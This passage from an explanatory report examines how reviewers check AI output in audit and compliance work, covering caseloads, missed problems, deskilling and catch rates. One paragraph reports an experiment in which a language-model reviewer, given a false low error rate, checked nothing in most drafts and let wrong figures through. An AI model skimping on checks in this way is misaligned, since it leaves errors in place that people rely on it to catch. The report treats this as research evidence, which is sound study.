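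Its results for other clients were smaller. A German financial company reportedly saved 50% when the tool compared its policies with EU rules on digital resilience. An Asian adhesives manufacturer saved 30–40%, and checking took two-thirds of the manual time. A firm that planned for a 71% saving and achieved 35% would need more than twice the staff hours it budgeted (65% of the original time instead of 29%). The 71% is therefore a poor basis for setting caseloads, even if it is accurate for that client.

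### How many problems a faster review misses

A simple model shows what a time saving can cost. Suppose a set of reports contains *D* serious problems. The tool finds a share *s* of them. The reviewer catches a share *c* of those the tool misses, and wrongly dismisses a share *w* of those it finds. (This *s* is not the *s* of the earlier rule about accuracy.) The number of problems that nobody acts on is

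*D*[(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *sw*]

The first product is the number of problems that both the tool and the reviewer miss, and the second is the number that the tool finds but the reviewer dismisses.

In an invented example, 1,000 reports contain 100 serious problems. An unaided reader takes two hours per report, or 2,000 hours in all, and misses 15 of the problems. An assisted review takes 20 minutes per report, or 333 hours in all.

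| Share the tool finds (*s*) | Share of the rest the reviewer catches (*c*) | Share of findings she wrongly dismisses (*w*) | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16 |

With a tool that finds 90% of the problems, the faster review also catches more of them, provided the reviewer accepts every real finding. Even if she found none of the rest herself, the team would miss only 10 problems. With a tool that finds 70%, the team misses six more problems than the unaided reader would. To match that reader, the reviewer has to catch half of the problems the tool misses, which she probably can't do in 20 minutes if it means reading the annexes.

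Wrong dismissals can undo the advantage of a good tool. If the reviewer dismisses one in ten of the tool's real findings, the team loses nine problems, more than the seven that she and the tool both overlook. If she dismisses more than one in six, the team does worse than the unaided reader, no matter how well she searches.

The break-even calculation applies here too. The assisted review saves 1,667 hours but, with the weaker tool, misses six more problems, so the firm saves about 278 hours for each additional problem missed. Few firms would work 278 hours to find one overdue policy review. A locked fire exit is far more serious, and this figure doesn't help a firm decide whether to risk missing one.

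The model counts all problems as equally serious and leaves out false alarms, which take up time and may lead the reviewer to dismiss real findings. It also treats *c* as fixed, although *c* depends on how many minutes she has. Although unaided readers catch 85% of problems overall, a firm can't assume that she will catch 85% of those the tool misses, because a finding in poor handwriting on a scanned page is hard for both the tool and the reviewer. Nobody knows *D* in real work, so the firm has to estimate *c* and *w* with seeded errors.

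The reviewer may also check less as the tool improves. In Lijo's mathematical model, a person weighs minutes of checking against the cost of an error. A better tool makes the work faster, but the same share of errors gets through until the tool is good enough to use unchecked. A mistaken belief about the tool does more harm. Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts had a 3% error rate when the true rate was 30%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a language model with costs written into its instructions, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in people.

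Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, uses a more detailed model to simulate checks on SNAP, the US food benefit programme. He assumes that an AI tool flags 80% of the errors that leave some trace in the case file, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If reviewers check only the flags, then in the terms used above *s* is 0.8, *w* is 0.2 and *c* is 0, so 36% of the errors that leave a trace survive even after staff have checked every flag. The tool can't flag errors that leave no trace, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

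Yet under the main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags. Using a tool that leaves a third of the detectable errors in place can still be a good use of staff time, because no state has enough people to check every case thoroughly. But the 80% figures are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood notes that AI's ability to find these errors is largely unproven.

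### Less coverage and worse judgement

An overloaded team can miss a problem because nobody opens the report, or because a reviewer opens it and overlooks the problem. The share of problems the team catches is its coverage (the share of problem cases it reviews) multiplied by the share of problems it recognises in those cases. A team that reviews 80% of the problem cases and recognises 70% of the problems in them catches 56% of all problems. The two kinds of miss need different remedies, since better training won't help with reports that nobody opens.

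Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, used a simulation to measure separately how many biased decisions auditors reviewed and how often they recognised the bias. AI agents allocated hospital beds to pairs of patients who differed only in something irrelevant, such as nationality, and other AI agents audited the decisions. When the auditors had enough capacity, they reviewed every biased decision and recognised the bias in 81.6% of them. With a limit of one review per time step, they caught fewer biased decisions, almost entirely because they reviewed only 65.6% of them. They recognised the bias in 85.7% of the biased decisions they did review, and the difference from 81.6% could easily be chance.

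Arslan had expected worse judgement because of research by DeZoort (1998) and Braun (2000) on auditors under time pressure. Braun studied auditors' attention to the qualitative aspects of misstatements, meaning their nature rather than their size. A typing slip and a backdated invoice may both overstate revenue by £5,000, but only the invoice suggests fraud. An auditor with a tight time budget (the hours her firm allows for a piece of work) may add up the errors correctly without asking how they arose, and her workpaper will still look complete.

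The simulation doesn't refute this concern. Its auditors were copies of GPT-4o-mini, which can't get tired or worry about a deadline. The limit reduced the number of decisions they could review without shortening the time they could spend on each, so there was little reason for their judgement to suffer. The audited runs also produced only 70 biased pairs. The pathologists' study described earlier provides some evidence that human reviewers' judgement does suffer, since it found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's answer.

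A larger caseload can create time pressure even when no one sets a deadline. A partner at KPMG in India, writing in Business Today, imagines a team that goes from reviewing 50 decisions a day to 500 and, without intending to, gradually shifts from reviewing them to just approving them. If one person handled all the decisions in a seven-hour day, the time for each would fall from more than eight minutes to 50 seconds.

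Rare errors are a further difficulty. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. An audit reviewer may see the tool's errors far less often. In the invented example, a tool that finds 90% of the problems misses ten in 1,000 reports. At 20 minutes per report, the reviewer works about 33 hours, on average, for each problem the tool missed.

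Combining several people's judgements reduced most errors in the study, but not the misses in that 10% condition. A majority vote increases misses when each person is more likely than not to miss the target. If three people each miss 60% of targets independently, the majority misses about 65%. Escalating a report when any one of them objects would cut misses to about 22%, but would also send more harmless reports to the specialist.

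More review time doesn't always help. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for wrongly depicted products in AI-generated advertisements. In reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers without AI findings marked only 35% of scenes as wrong, while the majority of reviewers who saw the findings marked 65% in the same advertisements. Some of the extra marks were probably mistakes, because reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's product findings although fewer than half matched the labels of people who hadn't seen them. Still, extra time may not help much if reviewers don't know what to look for.

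### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of extremely fast review comes from health insurance, not audit, and predates current AI tools. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

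Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work, but at five minutes each it would have been more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. Her caseload alone showed that she couldn't have read the files.

Cigna disputes this account. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the process, the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It describes the software as simple code matching, with no algorithms or AI. It also says doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and patients have already received the treatment by then. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says it sends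 claims without a matching code to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

The reply gives a reason to think that most denials were easy to reverse, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could review a claim individually in 1.2 seconds. Code matching also needs someone to notice exceptions. ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test because of bone pain. Cigna denied payment and then rejected the patient's appeal, partly because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test itself had shown one. Cigna paid after an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, a conclusion that a reviewer could not have reached from the mismatched code alone.

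No court has decided who is right. A federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's automated claim denials proceed. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent three million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

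### A company that doubled its output

Rising volume is better documented in software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study had records of 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers. Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026.

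The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed near 50%. Among the changes that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%, which suggests that reviews also became less thorough.

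The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this if she had time for only so many careful reviews and approved the additional work with a click, although some silent approvals may follow a careful reading.

But quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and reversals are a common sign that something went wrong. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Over the same period, automated review grew from about 19% to 84% of changes and may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found.

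He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, because these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed. The result is harder to apply to compliance work, where faults stay hidden longer. Faulty code often breaks something that customers use, whereas a summary that leaves out Castell's locked exits causes no trouble until there is a fire or another inspection.

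The company's reviewers also spent more time on some AI-written changes, which took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers. Research by He and colleagues found no increase in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A firm that measures only how fast people produce drafts would miss this extra review work.

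People elsewhere also review AI-written code somewhat less often, but AI may not be the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it.

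### What faster review can pay for

The unaided reader in the example has 2,000 hours for 1,000 reports. Few teams have that much time. The average organisation in Ponemon's survey assesses only 36% of its suppliers. A team that chose 360 of the 1,000 reports at random and read them in full would spend 720 hours. It would find 85% of the 36 problems in those reports and none of the other 64, so it would miss about 69 of the 100.

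Assisted review of all 1,000 reports takes 333 hours and misses 21 problems, even with the weaker tool. That leaves the team 387 hours, enough to read 193 reports in full. If the team can identify the riskiest reports, and these contain half of the missed problems, readers who find 85% of that half would cut the number missed to about 12. They might find fewer, because the remaining problems are likely to be harder to spot. Even without the full readings, assisted review is far better than the team's previous approach.

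This is a strong argument for speed, but only if the team has been leaving reports unread. A team that already reads every report gains no coverage from a 20-minute review. It benefits only if the tool finds more than its readers do, or if the team puts the freed hours to good use.

Speed and accuracy did improve together in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, and someone has to check that the claimant's documents meet the legal requirements. People who used an assistant with citations were more accurate and saved 24–34% of the time, depending on the requirement, though the time saving wasn't statistically significant for two requirements. The task is similar to compliance review because both involve comparing documents with a list of rules. These savings are far below the 83% in the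 invented example, and a firm might do well to plan for savings closer to the study's until it has timed its own work.

### Where the freed hours go

It is unclear whether audit firms have used the time that AI saves to do harder work or to lower fees and shrink teams. The published savings claims don't cover what firms did with the savings. Deloitte, for instance, reports what its clients' projects saved but not what happened to fees or staffing afterwards.

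Examples from other fields suggest that organisations may use efficiency gains from AI to handle more work. At the software company, developers used their gains to produce more and larger changes, while the typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before. The US health agency HRSA at one point planned to judge its audit-summary tool by the increase in audits per auditor. The executive who helped develop Cigna's claims system told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna says the savings from the process go to its clients.

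Fixed fees and competition may both discourage a financial auditor from reinvesting the hours an AI tool saves. If the fee is fixed, the firm keeps any hours it saves. If a competitor bids lower because its own tool saves time, the firm may have to cut its fee and then can't afford to spend the saved hours elsewhere. A promise to reinvest them is therefore weak unless someone puts the hours in the audit plan.

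An internal audit department can follow its own hours more easily. It can compare the time spent on each type of work before and after it introduced the tool, for a similar number of reports. If routine review falls by 1,667 hours and work on high-risk files rises by 400, the department has reinvested 24% of the saving. If the high-risk hours haven't changed, the time has gone to larger caseloads, other duties or a smaller team, regardless of the plan in the business case.

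### Working out a caseload

A sound caseload is based on the time a competent check takes. Naito states the condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs needing review, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. He notes that fatigue and overload reduce effective capacity below the hours available, and that the number of undetected errors rises with volume even if the tool and the reviewers remain as accurate as before.

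To find *L*, a firm can give experienced reviewers a few dozen typical reports with seeded errors and no quota, and time the checks that reach the catch rate it requires. It should use the mean time, because a few long reports take up much of the total time. If nine reports take 15 minutes each and the tenth takes two hours, the median is 15 minutes but the mean is 25.5. A caseload based on the median would give the team only 59% of the time it needs.

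One state did this kind of timing before choosing what to check in SNAP cases. Chohlas-Wood reports that experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes to check income alone, and about seven and a half to check income and other parts of the case. With 100 staff hours, the state could check at least 1,200 cases for income errors alone, or about 800 cases for a broader set of errors. Neither choice is obviously right, but the state knew how much staff time each required before it set a target.

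Higher stakes justify a longer check. In Lijo's model, if it takes an average of *k* minutes to find an error that is there, the best checking time is

*k* × ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k*/(*H* − *R*)

Here *q* is the tool's error rate, *H* is the number of minutes wasted by an error that gets through, and *R* is the number of minutes needed to correct one during review. When *q* is below *q*₀, checking isn't worth the time. With *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and a tool that errs in 10% of cases, the formula gives about 12 minutes of checking if an error that gets through wastes 10 hours, and about 24 minutes if it wastes 100. The result depends on an accurate estimate of *k*. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and that steady searching finds every kind of error, though searching won't do that if she only opens links.

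A tool's accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how many cases need human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. For 1,000 reports at 40 minutes each, that difference would be 64 hours of review. The system that needed less review may have been better at identifying which of its answers were doubtful.

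At the retailer that buys from Castell, the annex search takes 35 minutes and the source links take another five, so each report takes 40 minutes. A reviewer might have 25 hours (1,500 minutes) a week for this work after meetings and training. The retailer should keep some of that time in reserve for corrections, questions to suppliers and unusually long files, because otherwise a busy week creates a backlog that quiet weeks may never clear. If it holds back 15%, she has 1,275 minutes, enough for 31 reports.

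Suppose 60 reports arrive each week. Reviewing them takes 2,400 minutes, so the retailer needs two reviewers, who have 2,550 minutes between them. If a manager gives all 60 to one reviewer, that reviewer has 25 minutes for each report even with no time held in reserve, which is too little for the annex search.

### When the queue is too long

The retailer might have only one reviewer for the 60 reports while it recruits another. She could spend less time on each report, or review some fully and leave the rest for later. The better choice depends on how quickly she can find problems in a report and how well the firm can rank the reports by risk.

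If the easiest problems turn up early, a short check of every report can find more problems than a full check of half of them. Suppose a 20-minute check finds 63% of problems and a full 40-minute check finds 86%. A reviewer who has an average of 20 minutes per report can find 63% of the problems by giving every report the short check, but only 43% by fully checking a random half. If the firm can choose a half that contains 80% of the problems, full checks of that half find 69%, slightly more than short checks of every report.

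At Castell, though, a short check that stopped before the annexes would miss the locked exits, so full checks of the riskiest suppliers would be better. A firm can use seeded errors to test whether short or full checks suit its own cases.

Ranking by risk also helped in Arslan's simulation. When the overloaded AI auditors took the riskiest decisions first, they reached 91.7% of the biased ones instead of 65.6%, with no extra capacity. The share they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though that gain could be due to chance. The ranking has to use more than the tool's rating, because the tool rated Castell "Low risk", which would put it at the back of the queue. The retailer could move up every factory whose audit includes more than one visit or an annex that the summary doesn't cite.

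A ranked queue needs a time limit, or the lowest-ranked cases may never reach a reviewer. The retailer could move up any report that has waited four weeks and review a few at random from the bottom each week. It could also borrow a trained colleague, ask suppliers to spread their submissions over the year, or delay new contracts until someone has checked the supplier.

A company that uses a lighter check for some suppliers should choose them before the backlog builds up, based on how much harm a missed error could do. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Reports that nobody has checked should stay in the queue marked as unreviewed, and the manager who renews the contracts should not see their ratings.

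## Choosing reviewers and keeping their skill

Reviewing 31 supplier audits a week only works if the reviewer understands what she reads. Someone who doesn't know why locked exits matter could spend the full 40 minutes on the Castell audit, open Annex C and still approve the "Low risk" rating.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs to know the subject, the entity under review and the tool's known faults. Suppose Brightwell's attestation says that its access controls work only if each customer reports departing payroll staff within a day, and the tool's summary includes this condition accurately. A reviewer who knows the subject sees that her own company is responsible for part of the control. If she also knows the company, she may remember that its shops often report departures weeks late. If she knows that the tool tends to lose scanned tables, she will open the original to check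 for further conditions. A reviewer without this knowledge would see that the statement is true and its link works, and would check no further.

Knowledge of the tool's faults has to come mainly from the people who tested it. Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics told Raconteur that firms have too often introduced AI with little training in how to evaluate its output. In the same article, Akber Datoo, who runs a data consultancy, argues that reviewing AI-influenced financial reports takes a working knowledge of data science. The central team that certifies a tool does need that knowledge, but a page of examples of what the tool has missed would probably be more useful to the person who checks Castell's summary.

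A junior may be better than her manager at using the tool. She can upload the file, write a good prompt and open every link, but to judge the result she needs to know what a good answer would contain, and people learn that mostly by reading many such reports. "We can teach people to prompt," says Phillippa O'Connor, PwC UK's chief people officer, in The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). A manager can test whether a junior is ready to judge the output by asking her, before she sees the summary, what the report should cover and what would worry her. If she can't answer, she can still check links, but someone else should decide whether to accept the output.

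A specialist is necessary when more reading wouldn't help the general reviewer. A general reviewer could read a valuation report twice and still not know whether its discount rate is aggressive, or study a penetration test without knowing which weakness an attacker could use. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* describes a trial in which 100 AI agents reviewed a real company's financial statements. KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents sometimes asked better questions than the human team, but an accountant had to step in when one failed on a regulatory point. Someone who knew only how to run the agents might well have missed the error.

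### How skill can be lost

An experienced reviewer notices a missing carve-out because she has read fifty attestation reports. If she now reads summaries and opens only two full reports a year, her sense of what a report should contain may fade, or go out of date as the reports change.

Trainee auditors have traditionally spent much of their time matching invoices to ledger entries and collecting evidence. The work is dull, but seeing many ordinary invoices makes it easier to notice an odd one. Juniors may never get this practice if AI takes over these tasks, and Phil Broadbery of the accountancy firm PKF Littlejohn asks in Raconteur how the industry will then train auditors. A lack of practice is harder to fix in a junior than in an expert, because the junior has no earlier skill to recover.

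### Measured losses among doctors

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, but it was active only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after.

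Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and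 thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The study's other figures add to the doubt. With the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it, though that gap could be chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors had become less attentive even with the tool's help, or something unrelated to AI was lowering detection on all days. Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be chance.

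A later and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
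|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant result was the less experienced doctors' gain while they used the tool. These doctors may have been improving anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss, if it was real, may therefore be temporary, ending some time after the tool is gone. This would reassure a hospital more than an audit firm, whose reviewers will go on using the tool every week.

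*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even provides weak evidence that AI may help trainees build skill. Doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later work than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. The tool also marks spots on images the trainee is already looking at, so she sees the whole bowel and gets extra examples. A trainee who reads a summary may never see the source. If that difference matters, a tool that highlights passages in the full report would be better for training than one that replaces the report with five sentences.

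These studies also measured how well doctors work without AI, which is only part of a reviewer's skill. They didn't count how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught.

### Accountants who lost their software

The evidence closest to auditing comes from accounting. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm whose accountants relied on software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machinery as they age. The firm withdrew the software during a reorganisation. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants then couldn't do the work, which caused major problems for clients.

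The researchers attribute the loss to reliance on the software, which they say made both the staff and the organisation complacent. People paid less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own competence and to assessing its output. Staff and managers may not notice the loss, presumably because the work still gets done as long as the software runs. This is a case study of one firm, so it can show that such a loss happens but not how often. The accountants were also preparing figures, not auditing them. But a reviewer's job is to assess output, so the warning applies to audit review better than the colonoscopy results do.

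In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that firms have to let obsolete skills go, but sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough. A reviewer who signs off on a rating is in that position.

The other claims about auditors are mostly opinion. Niels van Nieuw Amerongen, a Dutch accounting professor whose chair is sponsored by an accounting group, says in Nyenrode Business University's *AI in auditing* (2026) that AI "causes us to unlearn certain skills". He worries most about critical thinking. He may be right, but he offers no measurements.

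### Fewer graduates, and why

The number of juniors that firms hire now limits the number of experienced reviewers they will have later. Scottish Financial News' *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes over entry-level tasks* gives these UK intakes, which cover the whole of each firm and not just audit:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 1,399 | 942 | −33% |
| Deloitte | 1,700 | 1,400 | −18% |
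| EY | 1,800 | 1,600 | −11% |
| PwC | 1,600 | 1,500 | −6% |

The 29% cut that the press usually reports for KPMG matches the roughly 1,000 people it expected to hire in 2025, not the 942.

The timing is a reason to doubt that AI was the main cause. The tools of 2023 and 2024 were far weaker than today's, and KPMG expected to hire slightly more people in 2025, when the tools had improved. KPMG could still have cut its earlier intake in anticipation of better tools. Job adverts suggest a broader slump. Between 2023 and 2025, adverts for UK accountancy graduates on the job board Indeed fell by 44%, and adverts for all graduate jobs fell by 33%. AI may have contributed to both declines, and the extra fall in accountancy has other possible causes. Accountancy Age's *The Big Four’s new favourite grad is AI* (2025) mentions offshoring and a subdued consulting market.

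The firms' own explanations vary. PwC's UK chief executive named weak productivity as the biggest reason for a smaller intake, according to Fortune (2025), and O'Connor says the firm's UK job cuts had much more to do with the market than with AI. Stan (2026) reports in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* that PwC is hiring fewer junior accountants and more data scientists in the US. In October 2026 the UK chief executive said he expected hiring of young people to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). PwC sells advice on AI and wants graduates to apply, so it has reasons to give either explanation.

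KPMG has since moved to cut more senior staff too. *KPMG plans to cut jobs in auditing division* (Booth, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the firm planned to shed up to 440 UK audit staff, mainly assistant managers who were already qualified accountants, whom one would expect to review juniors' work. KPMG blames low attrition. Large firms usually count on 15–20% of staff leaving each year, and fewer leave in a poor job market. Weak demand for audits is a poor explanation, because KPMG's audit business had grown by 5%, according to City AM's *As KPMG looks to cut hundreds of staff, expect more layoffs*. If low attrition fully explains the cuts, KPMG will end up with about as many experienced auditors as it had planned.

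A weak economy and slow staff departures seem to explain the cuts in graduate hiring up to 2025 better than AI does, though AI probably accounts for a growing share of them. The work juniors do may matter more than their number. A firm that hires 900 graduates and has them read contracts could end up with more good reviewers than one that hires 1,400 and has them forward summaries.

### Remedies

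The people who recommend the following remedies do not report testing them, so the only support for each is reasoning and indirect evidence from the colonoscopy studies.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish figures are a reason for some doubt. After the tool arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working without it almost half the time wasn't enough to prevent it.

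Feedback may be what was missing, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. An audit reviewer can get same-day feedback by reading one report without the tool, recording her findings and rating, and then comparing them with the tool's output and a colleague's reading. At the retailer, reading a 60-page audit this way takes two hours. That leaves 1,155 of her 1,275 minutes, enough for 28 assisted reviews, so she would finish 29 reports a week instead of 31. Besides training her, this gives that one report the most thorough review available.

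Training reviewers on cases with known errors is cheaper. A firm can save real failures, such as a summary that left out an annex, and ask trainees to find the fault before anyone explains it. The training set should include plenty of correct outputs, or trainees may learn to pass by rejecting everything. Trainees also need the full source so they can practise finding omissions. Seeded errors have a different purpose, which is to test the review.

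Rotation means moving people between reviewing AI output and doing the original work. The Norwegian doctors did something similar when they worked with the tool for months and then without it, and their unaided performance ended up about where it had started. This wasn't a test of rotation, because no comparison group kept using AI. Reviewers can also lose their knowledge of the entity when they rotate. A reviewer who moves to a new set of suppliers every six months won't remember that Castell runs an evening shift, so it is better to change her tasks than her suppliers.

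Reviewers have to start their careers with work that teaches them to judge. PwC UK decided not to automate or offshore some routine work, so that juniors would learn to see where accounts involve subjective judgement. O'Connor says the firm considered how it would train the people who will be its managers in three to five years. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that all four firms have recently overhauled their graduate programmes or are doing so now.

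In a compliance team, a trainee could begin by reading reports in full and comparing her conclusions with the tool's. She could then review low-risk suppliers while a senior colleague rereads some of her cases, and handle severe cases alone once she has shown that she catches errors in them. The most experienced reviewers could help set the tool's weights and thresholds, because they will have seen hundreds of odd ratings and be well placed to question those settings. Pay should rise as reviewers progress, because otherwise the good ones will leave for jobs that don't involve checking a tool's output.

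## Measuring whether the review works

### What six audit firms measured

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) found that in 2024 none of Britain's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) formally measured whether their automated tools made audits better or worse. The review covered technology that auditors use to assess risks or gather evidence. It describes an older generation of tools, because the FRC asked for the firms' information in April 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, which the review excluded.

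All six firms tested tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected answer or by reading its code. Specialists in audit methodology took part, and firms often tried a tool on a few audits first. But some firms had no written policy for this, and only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. Most recertified a tool only when it changed, and usually relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required recertification. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

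The firms did much less once a tool was in use. They counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and one firm compared these counts with targets. According to the FRC, those targets were for usage, although Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* describes that firm as the only one with indicators of the tools' contribution to quality.

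Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, replied that the effect of AI on audit quality is "a subjective matter". She added that KPMG monitors the adoption of all its tools and wants every auditor to use AI on every engagement. She has a point about whole audits. The FRC inspected 103 audits at these six firms in 2025/26, or about 17 per firm. If half of a firm's inspected audits had used a particular tool, the firm could compare only eight or nine audits with the tool to eight or nine without it, and those audits would differ in many other ways. Adoption figures don't measure quality either, but a firm can measure the narrower question of whether a reviewer finds an error that someone else knows is there.

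The FRC said firms had begun to modernise their oversight after the review started, according to caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025), a repost of a Financial Times story. In July 2026, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reported that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though its inspectors saw only limited use. The FRC also announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI, but gave no date, and no results had appeared by late November 2026. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) explains that the FRC's November 2026 guidance covers a different problem, the risk to an auditor's independence from sharing AI-generated insights with the client.

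KPMG and PwC have also run AI audits in parallel with conventional ones. KPMG didn't rely on its trial, which used 100 agents, for its opinion on the accounts. A parallel audit could provide good measurements if someone counted the problems each team found and the other missed. The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports no such counts. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, which would be enough to start counting these problems.

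### Catch rate on seeded errors

The most direct test of a review is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Someone outside the review team takes a real report, agrees with another expert what the tool's output should contain, changes one thing in that output, and adds it to the review queue. For financial data, Lijo planted figures from an old period or another company, year-to-date figures, swapped digits, and ratios with the wrong numerator. For supplier reports, a firm could delete a carve-out from a summary or change a rating from "High" to "Low".

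Suppose a retailer plants 60 errors and its reviewers find and correct 42. The catch rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure, and a 95% Wilson interval shows how much uncertainty chance alone creates. Its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

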